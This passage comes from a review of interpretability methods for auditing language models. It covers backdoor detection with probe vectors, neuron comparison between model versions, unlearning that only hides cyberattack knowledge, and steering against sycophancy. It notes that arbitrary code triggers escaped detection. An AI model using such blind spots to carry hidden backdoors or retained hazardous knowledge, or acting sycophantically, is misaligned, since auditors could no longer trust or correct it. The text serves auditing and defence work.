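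A harder test used 48 small modifications to the model, each planting a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Each modification consists of a probe vector, which detects the trigger, and a representation vector, which writes the hidden response. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts written for the probe vector named it, compared with 49% of passages from a corpus search. But the researchers counted only the sign of the vector that worked better, and an auditor who didn't know which sign to use would get 35%. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts named it. This is a serious gap because someone hiding a backdoor could easily choose an arbitrary code.

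The method needs a direction as input, which can be a proposed concept or any activation. Its reward is a cosine, so it depends on the coordinates used for the residual stream.

### Auditing through neurons

If neurons are mostly as orderly as recent work suggests, an auditor may not need to train a new tool. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models in November 2026. They treat each neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. In a companion study, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to interpret neurons from different parts of a model in the same way.

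A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate each one, automatic descriptions, and readings from the Jacobian lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The main advantage is therefore that nobody has to collect labels.

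Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors and emergent misalignment. The comparison requires the weights of both versions, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

### What a correction leaves in place

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. These methods changed the weights, but a steering vector could fail in the same way, because adding one to stop a model from giving dangerous answers leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

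A correction can also fail to remove the behaviour it targets. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

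Directions still have advantages for shaping a model. Researchers can compute a persona vector from one set of prompts, apply it with very little computation, and quickly find out if they predicted its effect wrongly. But adding or subtracting a direction only increases or decreases a trait, while good behaviour depends on the situation. For example, a model should agree or disagree with a user based on whether the user is right. Subtracting a sycophancy vector might make the model disagree more often in either case, and adjusting the vector's strength can't specify when the model should agree.

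The Russian replies in Opus 4.6 suggest that many of these tools are better used to find faulty training examples than to steer the model. Steering it away from Russian might have stopped those replies, but the same fault also produced replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Reading the activations led the researchers to the faulty examples, which a developer can remove.
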